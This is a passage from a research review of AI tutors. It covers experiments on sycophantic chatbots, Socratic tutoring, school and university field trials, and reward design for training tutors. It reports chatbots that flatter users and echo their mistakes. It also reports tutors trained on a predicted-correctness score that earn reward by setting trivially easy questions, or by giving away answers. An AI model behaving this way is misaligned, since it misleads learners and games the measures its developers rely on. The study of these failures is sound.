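People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison as a main test. They had planned to compare examples that fitted the guess with examples that broke it, and that difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. Examples that broke the guess may have helped less than random ones because a set like 2-8-14 still goes up in equal steps, so someone who sees it can give up "up by 2" and adopt another rule that is too narrow.

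The chatbot that praised people did slightly better than the ordinary one, but the difference could be due to chance. What the chatbot showed people seems to have mattered more than how much it praised them.

The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence in their guesses by an average of 5.4 points, and examples chosen to fit their guesses raised it by 9.5. Examples that contradicted their guesses lowered it by 20.6 points, and random examples lowered it by 56.8. Most people who saw random examples didn't find the rule either, but they had at least learned to doubt their guesses.

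Doubt may also have led some people to quit. In the group with random examples, 16.1% left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw examples that fitted. Counting everyone who left as a failure would lower the random-example group's success rate to roughly 25%, still about four times the ordinary chatbot's.

An AI tutor makes a similar choice when it picks the next exercise. A pupil who got (−8) − (−5) right by a faulty method will also get (−9) − (−4) right, and only a question such as (−5) − (−8) will expose the mistake.

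The experiment is only partly comparable to tutoring, because the puzzle took about five minutes, nobody was trying to learn a skill, and the design did not include telling people whether a guess was right. It also does not show why the ordinary chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest preference training as one cause, but the model may also have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples.

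### Users' mistakes in the chatbot's advice

A chatbot can also repeat a user's mistakes as advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults with little experience of chatbots rank items for imaginary survival situations. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking, which the researchers compared with experts' rankings.

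People who started with poorer rankings got poorer advice from the chatbot. Each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the chatbot's recommendations. When the chatbot repeated more of a person's errors, that person's final ranking tended to be worse.

This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have their errors repeated. Some wrong items may be tempting enough that GPT-4o would have recommended them anyway. To tell whether GPT-4o was echoing people's errors or making the same ones independently, the researchers would need to compare its advice with that of a chatbot that had never seen the person's ranking.

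The researchers did randomise training. Everyone watched a video that warned about sycophancy. Some then got general advice on writing prompts, while others learned specific defences, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism. The specific defences made GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. They did not reduce the share of errors it repeated, and people's final rankings did not improve significantly. Teaching students to ask better questions is therefore a doubtful substitute for a tutor that corrects them.

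*Invisible Saboteurs* gives more direct evidence that agreement does harm. In the study, 24 novice students tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs using two chatbots, one sycophantic and one that corrected them. Each student used both, on different programs. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the sycophantic one, which is hard to distinguish from none. They rated the two chatbots about equally highly.

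Before and after each task, the students also rated how sure they were that statements about the program were true. When a student started with a wrong belief, the correcting chatbot moved it towards the truth on average, while the sycophantic one made no significant difference. But the number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The students mostly became more confident in what was true. They were not tested later on a new program.

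Correction didn't work on everyone. One student was convinced that a program was not overfitting (learning its examples too closely to handle new ones). When the chatbot explained that it was, the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

### Four kinds of feedback on a fence

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, came closer to ordinary tutoring. They taught adults to write equations for problems about fences. To find people who needed the lesson, they first asked for an equation for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, with 200 feet of fencing and no fence on the river side. One correct answer is x + 2y = 200. They excluded everyone who answered correctly and continued until 400 others had finished.

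These 400 participants worked through three problems: a yard with a gate, a yard divided by internal fences, and a pen whose sides were made of materials with different prices. Asher and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of feedback.

- One group saw whether they were right, along with the correct equation.
- Another also saw a diagram and a general explanation, the same for everyone.
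- A third saw all of this and, after an error, a short explanation of that particular error, written on the spot by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- The remaining group chatted with a tutor that also ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. After an error, it asked questions meant to lead them to the answer, a method known as Socratic tutoring.

The Socratic tutor could not leave a mistake uncorrected indefinitely. Ordinary code checked whether each equation was right and passed the result to the model. The prompt instructed the model to be encouraging and withhold the answer. If there was still no correct equation after six replies, new instructions directed the model to give the answer and explain it.

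Participants in the Socratic group made 206 errors on their first attempts, and the tutor guided them to the right equation after 131 of these (64%). Of the 91 people who made an error, 89% corrected at least one this way.

Everyone then took a test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as one about a yard with two gates. The table shows the average scores on these questions and participants' ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

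| Feedback | Test score | "The feedback was helpful" | "The session was frustrating" | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 4.18 | 3.13 | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 4.43 | 3.23 | 6.8 |
| Explanation of the person's own error | 42% | 4.77 | 3.05 | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 5.03 | 2.53 | 13.3 |

The Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher than the two explanation groups combined, enough to move an average learner to about the 59th percentile. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so it is unlikely that they went looking for this result. But the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = .048), and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half an SD.

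The gain did not extend to the other two questions, on which the four groups did about equally well. One was another fence with a missing side, like the river problem, and the other combined several features. On the missing-side question, the average rose from 15% before practice to 64% afterwards, although no group had practised it. Some of that rise is expected because participants were chosen for getting such a question wrong, but practice on similar problems probably helped too.

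Explaining the answer did not reliably teach more than showing it, and adding an explanation of the person's own error to the general explanation had no detectable benefit. This is surprising, since explanations usually help. Beginners may have learned as much by comparing their equation with the right one, or people who got two explanations may have had too much to read.

### More learning or more time?

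The Socratic group practised for nearly twice as long as the others. In another six minutes, the other groups could have done perhaps three more problems and might have caught up. Asher and colleagues predict that questions would still work better for learners with large gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

An older study, *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007), offers some support for that prediction. It compared tutoring conversations with less interactive teaching of the same physics content. Conversation was clearly better when beginners studied material written for more advanced students, but it had no reliable advantage when the material suited the students' level. A tutor that asks six questions about every slip may therefore waste a capable student's time.

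The test came straight after the practice, so it can't show what people remembered a week later. That gap is common in this field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of language model tutors and found little evidence on human learning, especially on whether it lasts or carries over to new problems.

The participants were also adults, about 40 years old on average, and the researchers paid them to finish. Children can be less patient. In a trial in British schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervising an AI tutor often had to step in because its Socratic questions went on longer than pupils could tolerate.

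Socratic tutoring also differed from the other feedback in several ways, any of which might have produced the gain. It let people try again, split the problem into smaller parts and responded to their errors, all in a friendly tone. The language model itself may have been unnecessary, since a designer could write questions for the most common errors in advance, as the Cognitive Tutor's designers did with hints.

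People who corrected more of their errors with the Socratic tutor did better on the test and felt less frustrated. This is consistent with the idea that correcting your own mistakes helps you learn. But people who find a subject easier will also correct more of their errors, and Asher and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance.

### A correction without the word "wrong"

One conversation that Asher and colleagues reproduce is about a rectangular yard at a dog daycare. The owners have 500 feet of fencing, and one of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but the participant wrote x + 2y = 500.

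That equation leaves out a whole side instead of 10 feet of it. If x is 100, the equation gives y = 200, and a yard of that size with a 10-foot gate would need 590 feet of fencing.

The tutor began by telling the participant, "You're off to a great start by using the variables x and y!" The problem had told people to use x and y, so this praise had little substance. The tutor then asked for the perimeter of the yard without a gate. The participant answered 2x + 2y = 500, and the tutor replied "Spot on!" and asked how the gate would change the amount of fencing.

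The participant explained that the side with the gate wasn't needed and gave x + 2y = 500 again. After two friendly replies from the tutor, the participant was still making the original mistake. If the conversation had stopped there, it would have been supportive non-correction, even though everything the tutor had said about the mathematics was true.

The tutor went on to tell the participant that subtracting the gate was the right idea, then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only a 10-foot section. The participant wrote, "Oh, it'd be 2x+2y-10=500". The tutor waited until then to confirm that the equation was correct and explain why.

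The tutor never said "wrong" or "no", but the participant evidently realised what the mistake was. The question helped because it was about the exact point of confusion. Asking again for "another look" in the same warm tone might have achieved nothing. The tutor also congratulated participants as soon as they entered a correct equation, so over three problems they could work out that a question meant the answer needed more work.

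The Memphis tutors were equally reluctant to say "no", but they usually supplied the missing information themselves and then asked whether the student understood. The Carnegie Mellon tutor kept going until the participant wrote a correct equation or the tutor had to give the answer. This persistence explains the difference in what students could learn more than the tutors' politeness does.

A single conversation chosen for a paper doesn't show how often the method works this well. After 75 of the 206 errors, the tutor's questions did not lead to a correct answer. Because every Socratic conversation was meant to be encouraging, the experiment can't show whether the same questions would have worked as well in a blunter tone.

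Other experiments have changed only the tutor's tone. *The Politeness Effect* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) combined results from students at two universities who were learning to use the factory simulation. Those with the polite tutor scored 19.5 on average and those with the direct tutor 15.6, a significant difference (p = .04). Students who had said they preferred indirect help benefited most. However, the analysis covered only 37 of the 51 students, partly because the researchers excluded those with extreme personality scores and those who could manage without help.

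In a larger classroom study with 132 high-school students, *Polite web-based intelligent tutors* (McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer, 2011) found no overall benefit from polite feedback, either immediately or later. Only the students who made the most errors seemed to gain from it. A tutor has to correct these students most often, so it may be worth being polite to them.

### When satisfaction tracks learning

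In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, people preferred the feedback that taught them most. The Socratic group found the session more interesting (by 0.38 SD) and less frustrating (by 0.39 SD) than the explanation groups did, and thought it had prepared them better for the test (by 0.52 SD). They also found it less draining, although it took almost twice as long. The difference in how draining people found it was greatest among those who had done worst on the river problem.

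This is the reverse of the Harvard physics experiment, where students learned more from the active class but felt they had learned less. Both lessons made people work for the answer. Perhaps the results differed because the fence tutor broke the work into small steps, so people kept getting something right, while the Harvard students had no individual tutor.

The same ratings were less reliable for the other kinds of feedback. People who read an explanation of their own error rated the feedback 0.59 points more helpful than people who saw only the answer, but they scored just one percentage point higher on the test. Combined, the three groups that received explanations or tutoring rated their feedback significantly more helpful than the answer-only group did, but they did not score significantly higher.

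A clear explanation feels helpful, but people who read one could not try the problem again to check whether they had understood it, as people with the Socratic tutor could. This may be why the Socratic tutor group judged their own learning more accurately, though the experiment did not test this directly.

The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* could see how well their programs were running, and they accurately rated them as more improved after working with the chatbot that corrected them. Yet some blamed the worse session on their own questions rather than on the chatbot. People may judge their results fairly well without knowing how much the chatbot contributed.

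For developers, a single user's rating is a weak guide to that user's test score. Across all 400 people in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, test scores had a correlation of 0.31 with how well prepared people felt and 0.26 with how helpful they rated the feedback. The number of practice problems people got right on the first attempt was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.58, although it partly reflects what they already knew. Any tutor that checks answers can record this number.

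## AI tutors in schools and universities: the field trials

Several research teams have tested AI tutors in ordinary schools and universities, in some cases for a year or more. Most found modest gains in learning or none, and one found a large fall in grades. The trials compared students with and without an AI tutor, or a tutor that gave answers with one that gave hints. None compared a tutor that corrected mistakes with one that let them stand, so the trials can't measure the harm done by encouraging students without correcting them. They do show how often students bring their mistakes to a tutor, and whether students notice when they aren't learning.

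Good trials are still scarce. In March 2026, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues found only 20 studies relevant to schools that gave strong evidence of cause and effect (*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*). AI tools improved students' work while students had them, but results were mixed once students worked without them. The November update (Stanford SCALE, 2026) counted 52 studies, but only five of the new ones tested AI with students in American schools.

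### High schools in Turkey

The best-known trial took place in Turkey in the 2023–24 school year. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without AI. One group practised without AI. Another used GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Base would give away the answer to a problem, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. The third used GPT Tutor, the same model with a prompt that included teachers' input and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

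| Tutor | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are percentages of the other group's average, not percentage points. If students without AI had averaged 50 out of 100 on the exam, a 17% drop would mean an average of 41.5.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch. A student who asks it for 1/2 + 1/3 and copies down 5/6 gets the practice problem right without learning about common denominators.

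GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its students more than doubled their practice grades and then did no better on the exam than students who had never had AI. It therefore doesn't prove that a well-designed tutor solves this problem, though people often cite it as proof. The hints may have let students get past the steps without learning them, much as the last hint did for students who gamed the Cognitive Tutor. The two chatbots also differed in more than one way, so the trial can't show whether withholding answers or the teachers' input prevented the harm.

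The students who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam than those without AI, but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't.

GPT Base gave students answers before they had tried to work them out, so the harm it caused did not come from encouraging them without correcting their mistakes. But students may think a session went well with either kind of tutor.

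### Does AI help remove the struggle?

The Turkish result may mean that AI harms learning by taking away the effort that produces it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports this explanation with randomised experiments in which 1,222 people worked on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had an AI assistant. After losing it, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. These effects appeared after about ten minutes with the assistant.

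Productive struggle takes persistence, so this loss could matter. But the experiments were short, and people may have given up because they were annoyed at losing a helpful tool. Their persistence may return by the next day.

Other experiments fit this reading less well. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone or with a textbook and an AI tutor. Students with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher. Some of them could use it throughout, while others had to read on their own first. The students with unrestricted access did significantly better, though they should have learned less if early help removes useful effort.

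Reading a chapter alone is much less of a struggle than inventing a formula for consistency, so this result doesn't contradict Kapur's. It suggests that students can ask an AI tutor for help early without learning less, at least when they are studying a text for an exam that pays for good results. The Turkish students were practising problems, where it is easier to get the answer without doing the work.

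How students use a tutor also matters. In an experiment at a Chilean university, the economist Sebastian Gallegos gave students guidance on using a course's AI assistant to learn. They began to use it more like a tutor, found it more useful and scored 0.21 SD higher on the final exam. Gallegos concludes that learning gains come more from guidance on using the assistant than from adopting it.

### Middle schools in Tennessee

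The second interpretation is that most students hardly use AI tutors, so what the tutors say has little effect. The strongest evidence comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes.

In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos. Pupils could also chat with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, which asks questions and gives hints but doesn't give answers. The other grades continued as before, which in 14 of the 18 schools included using other practice software that had no chatbot.

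Pupils in the chosen grades did about 0.06 SD better per school year. The first-year gain was 0.02 SD and could easily have been zero. The second-year gain was 0.08 SD, which was statistically significant and would move an average pupil to about the 53rd percentile. In the Cognitive Tutor trial, too, a benefit appeared only in the second year, although in Tennessee the difference between the years could be due to chance.

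Khan Academy's staff prefer a larger figure, Oreopoulos and Low's estimate that a full year of taking part would have produced a gain of 0.14 SD. Pupils left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed the pupils who had improved most. In a blog post, Khan Academy suggests interpreting the 0.14 SD as the benefit of Khan Academy and Khanmigo over other educational software. That is reasonable for the program as a whole, but the figure is too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit.

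It is less clear that Khanmigo contributed anything. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found an average gain of about 0.005 SD per hour, and about 0.009 SD in the classrooms where pupils mastered the most skills per hour of practice. Practice alone could therefore explain the whole gain. Among pupils who had the program, those who mastered more skills improved more. After the researchers accounted for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more than those who chatted less. Pupils chose how much to chat, so this comparison can't rule out a small benefit.

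### What pupils said to Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils in the second year with records of their exercises. Nearly all (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
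| A click on a suggested prompt, such as "Help me check my answer" | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or something similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret. A pupil who types only "24" may not be thinking much, but a tutor that asks one small question after another invites such replies. The productive part of the fence conversation at Carnegie Mellon was also mostly short answers.

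The 17% is the trial's most important number for supportive non-correction, because in most sessions with a mistake the pupil never wrote to Khanmigo, so it had no chance to correct or endorse anything. The pupils could still find out that they were wrong, since the exercise software marked their answers. One pupil asked Khanmigo for the answer, saying there was no point in trying again because the software had already marked the problem wrong. Software that marks every answer limits the damage a chatbot can do by being too agreeable, a protection students don't have when they take homework to an ordinary chatbot.

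In some of the conversations that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, Khanmigo corrects mistakes gently. When asked how they had got 48, one pupil said they had multiplied 6 by 8. Khanmigo replied "Great start", explained that this was the area of a rectangle, and asked what the pupil should do next for a triangle. The reply is warm and also corrects the pupil, provided they realise that 48 is wrong. Oreopoulos and Low didn't count how often Khanmigo corrected mistakes or praised wrong answers.

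In a smaller experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly varied, within a single class, whether pupils had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Help from the tutor made pupils more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the benefit was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### The University of Maryland

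Students at the University of Maryland used their AI tutor even less, yet their grades appeared to fall. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in fall 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on each course's own materials. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would offer the tutor.

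In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower, enough to take an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 SD and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with access also had 0.90 SD lower participation in activities on the course website, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

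Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these results are not believable. Only about 15% of the students who had access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the tutor affected only the students who used it, and the same 15% applied in the courses with the clearest results, those students' grades would have to have fallen by about 2.5 SD on average. That would take a typical student from the middle of the class to near the very bottom, which is very unlikely to result from asking a chatbot a few questions.

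Bartanen also objects to calling the software a tutor, because by default it gave direct answers. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say their findings don't establish what a more supportive tutor would do.

Access to the tool could still have lowered grades by changing courses in some other way. Having an official AI tool might have encouraged students to use ChatGPT and similar products, which the university's records don't cover. Instructors with the tool might have answered fewer questions or set fewer online activities. Alternatively, some of these instructors may have been stricter markers. Random assignment makes this less likely, but 30 instructors are few enough for chance differences to matter, even with thousands of students.

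Bartanen's objection is strong enough that nobody should cite the 0.37 as the effect of using an AI tutor. The trial is better evidence of how students use one. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and about 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests. Only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work, so the tutor rarely saw work that might have revealed a misconception it could correct.

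The university has not acted on either interpretation. It is still holding off on offering the tool more widely, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). The provost, Jennifer King Rice, who commissioned and co-wrote the study, said it had produced no clear findings.

### British schools and a tutor that starts from a mistake

The trial closest to the problem of uncorrected mistakes took place in five British secondary schools. It tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on Eedi, the mathematics platform whose pupils' answers Imran and Bulathwela studied. Eedi's multiple-choice questions are designed to reveal misconceptions. When a pupil's answer revealed one, the platform opened a text chat with a tutor. Unlike pupils in Tennessee and Maryland, these pupils didn't have to decide to ask for help.

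The researchers randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor checked each LearnLM message before the pupil saw it, and pupils thought they were talking to a person in both cases. According to the trial's own report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 165 pupils took part, and the supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with few or no changes. After chatting with LearnLM, pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after chatting with a human tutor.

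The trial had so few pupils that the safest conclusion is that supervised LearnLM did about as well as the human tutors. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* discusses this trial alongside another that also found benefits from using AI in live tutoring chats, and notes the possible loss of the personal connection that human tutors provide. The British pupils believed they had a human tutor, so the trial can't show whether they would have tried as hard with a tutor they knew was an AI.

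Both kinds of tutor in this trial were supposed to correct the misconception, so the trial can't show how much pupils would have lost without correction. The high approval rate is mildly reassuring about LearnLM's replies, but the supervisors were human tutors, who may share some habits with those in Memphis. A tutor who would reply "okay" to a wrong answer might approve a draft that does the same.

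### Would a warmer tutor help?

An AI tutor's corrections can't help students who don't use it, so if low use is the main problem, there is a reasonable case for making the tutors more pleasant. Low use is common. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutoring program in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions.

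A tutor that sometimes fails to correct mistakes could still correct more of them overall if pupils consult it more often. Suppose pupils make 100 mistakes. They consult a strict tutor about 17 and it corrects them all, whereas they would consult a warmer tutor about 40 and it would correct half, or 20. The 17 is an estimate based on the Tennessee results, and the other numbers are invented.

The warmer tutor would also let 20 mistakes pass. The pupils who made them will still know they were wrong if the exercise software marks their answers, but otherwise some will become more confident in a misconception. An equally warm tutor that always corrected mistakes would correct all 40, and the research on politeness and wise feedback suggests that developers can combine warmth with correction.

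None of the trials varied how warm the tutor was, so they can't show whether warmth brings students back. The Tennessee trial gives some reason to doubt that it does. Khanmigo was already friendly. In the paraphrased conversations, it congratulates pupils for asking for help and tells one who doesn't know the answer not to worry. Most pupils still didn't use it. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically soon after an exercise loaded, but pupils sent no more messages than before. The company has since redesigned Khanmigo to take the initiative throughout practice, but the change came too late for the trial to test.

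*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor available to 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona during the 2025–26 school year. Pupils could talk aloud with a cartoon version of their own teacher, and half of them solved at least two problems a week. Jing Liu, who led both this study and the Maryland one, thinks the cartoon teacher made pupils want to use Goblins. But teachers also assigned the problems, which may have mattered more, and only 6% of pupils used it for half an hour a week. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less, though they may have been more motivated to begin with.

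Getting students to use a tutor more doesn't guarantee that they learn more. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged children to use literacy software. The children used it more, but their achievement didn't rise. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes more broadly that human oversight of AI tutors improves engagement but not achievement. A developer who makes a tutor warmer and then measures minutes of use could therefore record an improvement without any gain in students' unassisted performance.

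## Tutors trained on expert judgement and simulated students

To avoid training tutors on learners' approval, developers have tried basing the reward on experts' judgements of the tutor's replies, predictions of whether the student will get the next answer right, or a simulated student's score on a test at the end of the lesson. These rewards don't necessarily penalise a tutor for replying "Great work!" to the wrong answer 2/5 and going on to the next sum.

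### LearnLM and its instructions

In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues at Google warned that language models tend to agree with users and therefore often fail to identify a learner's mistake. They hoped to use preference training but weren't sure whether to collect preferences from learners, educators or both.

Their first tutor learned only by imitating conversations. Teachers helped write some of these. In others, language models played both tutor and learner, and the researchers' program flagged the learner's deliberate mistakes for the tutor. The conversations with more human writing were useful mainly for style, such as when to encourage a student, while the generated ones helped more with identifying and correcting mistakes.

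In *LearnLM*, Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues (2024) added preference training. They had concluded from talking to schools and companies that nobody could define good teaching for every subject and age, so they left the definition to whoever sets up the tutor. Each training conversation starts with written instructions about how to teach. Raters mark the model's replies by how well they follow these instructions, and the training favours the kind of reply that gets high marks. This worked much better than imitation alone. Modi and colleagues describe the raters no further, so it is unclear how many were teachers.

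The reward favours following instructions over pleasing the student, so whether encouraging without correcting lowers the reward depends on the instructions. Modi and colleagues tested LearnLM with one set for tutoring medical students that calls for "gently correcting misconceptions". Under another set, for algebra, the tutor should "share encouraging feedback when they make errors", but the feedback isn't explicitly required to reveal the error. A tutor that responded to the answer 2/5 with "Great effort!" would break the medical instructions but arguably follow the algebra ones.

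Experienced tutors did judge the finished model, some by playing learners in 49 set situations and others by reading the conversations and rating the teaching. The readers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model Google built it from. Those playing learners preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and the other two. They were also more willing to use a tutor again if they found it warm, even after the researchers accounted for how competent it seemed. Experts who read a lesson may therefore value things they would partly miss while taking it, which is a reason to prefer expert readers' judgement to learners' approval.

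The readers used a rubric of 29 statements, which covered whether the tutor guided the student to discover mistakes, gave clear feedback and delivered feedback in an encouraging way. A tutor that warmly accepted the wrong answer 2/5 would lose marks on some statements and gain them on others.

Experts may also disagree about whether a tutor has pointed out a mistake. Jurenka and colleagues had people with teaching expertise judge individual replies from two tutors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the judges' agreement on whether a reply clearly identified the student's mistakes was only 0.28 for one tutor and 0.23 for the other. They agreed much better on whether a reply kept the student participating (0.66 and 0.55). The figures for mistakes are rough because they come from just 24 and 16 replies. If they are close to correct, a reward model trained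 on such judgements would learn about correction from very noisy data.

### Predicting the next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, tried to reward what a reply achieves as well as how it looks to an expert. At each point in a set of recorded tutoring conversations, they collected four possible replies, one from the human tutor and three from language models of varying quality. Each reply got a score:

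score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is a student model's estimate of the chance that the student's next answer will be right, and r is GPT-4o's overall mark for the reply, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o used a rubric covering accuracy, progress, pinpointing the mistake, hints, withholding the answer and encouragement. The researchers set λ, the balance between y and r, at 0.5. Whenever one reply scored more than 0.1 higher than another, they used the pair to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to favour the higher-scoring reply.

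In one conversation, a student works on a problem in which Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half-dozen. The student says Chloe makes a profit of $60 on each dozen, forgetting to subtract the $50 she paid. The table shows three possible replies and their scores, assuming a mark of 4 out of 10 becomes 0.4.

| Reply | Chance of a right answer next | GPT-4o's mark | Score |
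|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor: it's not $60 profit, because she had to buy them; try again | 0.33 | 4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o: her profit on a half-dozen is $5; now recalculate the total | 0.59 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Trained model: there's a misunderstanding; how much is $50 divided by 2? | 0.84 | 10 | 0.92 |

The human tutor tells the student exactly what is wrong with $60 and gets by far the lowest score. The trained model gets the highest score by asking for a division that the student can hardly get wrong.

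This was typical. Students had a predicted 65% chance of answering correctly after the trained model's replies, compared with 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after the human tutors'. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the model achieved this mainly by setting easier tasks. Breaking a problem into small steps can be good teaching, as it was in the fence experiment at Carnegie Mellon, but a student can say that 50 divided by 2 is 25 without seeing why $60 was wrong.

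The score could therefore reward a tutor for encouraging a student without correcting her. Suppose the student answers 2/5 and the tutor replies, "Nice work! What's 2 times 3?" She will almost certainly say 6, so let y be 0.95, and let r, GPT-4o's rating of the reply, be a mediocre 0.5. The score is 0.725. A better tutor tells her that 2/5 is less than 1/2 and asks her to try again. If y is 0.3 and r is 0.9 for that reply, the score is only 0.6, and training would favour the tutor that ignored the mistake.

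These numbers are invented, and the trained model didn't learn to ignore mistakes. GPT-4o judged that 92% of the trained model's replies pinpointed the student's error, compared with 58% of the human tutors'. The rubric probably helped, since giving it less weight, by raising λ, generally lowered the rubric marks.

It is less clear whether the predictions apply to real students. GPT-3.5 played the student in the conversations that Scarlatos and colleagues used, so the student model was predicting another language model's answers. They also asked two university students to rank replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. The two rankings hardly agreed (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement), so people can't easily check these predictions by reading the replies.

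### Rewarding the final solution

Rewarding a tutor when the student's next answer is correct encourages it to ask easy questions. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether the student could solve the original problem after the conversation. Both the tutor and the student were small language models.

1. The program picks a mathematics problem with one numerical answer, which the student model can solve sometimes but not reliably.
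2. The tutor and the student discuss it for up to 16 turns. In about half the conversations, the student begins with an attempt, which may be wrong.
3. The student then attempts the whole problem eight times. The share of right answers is the solve rate.
4. Another language model judges the conversation, twice for whether the tutor gave too much away and twice for its style. One rejection is enough to fail the conversation.
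5. After eight conversations about the same problem, the program adjusts the tutor to make the ones with higher rewards more likely.

Apart from small adjustments for format and length, the reward is:

- if every judgement is favourable: the solve rate
- if any judgement is a rejection: the solve rate minus λ

Suppose λ is 0.75 and the student solves the problem in 6 of 8 attempts, a solve rate of 0.75. The tutor earns 0.75 if the conversation passes and 0 if it fails. In a stricter version, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues call "hard", a failed conversation earns −λ however well the student does afterwards.

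| Conversation | Right answers | Judges | Ordinary reward | "Hard" reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good guidance | 6 of 8 | Accept | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Too much help | 6 of 8 | Reject | 0 | −0.75 |
| Tutor gives the answer | 8 of 8 | Reject | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Patient guidance that mostly fails | 1 of 8 | Accept | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The last two rows show why the stricter "hard" reward might matter. With a difficult student, a tutor earns a higher ordinary reward by giving up and telling her the answer, but a higher "hard" reward by continuing to guide her.

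Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor with several values of λ and tested each version on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
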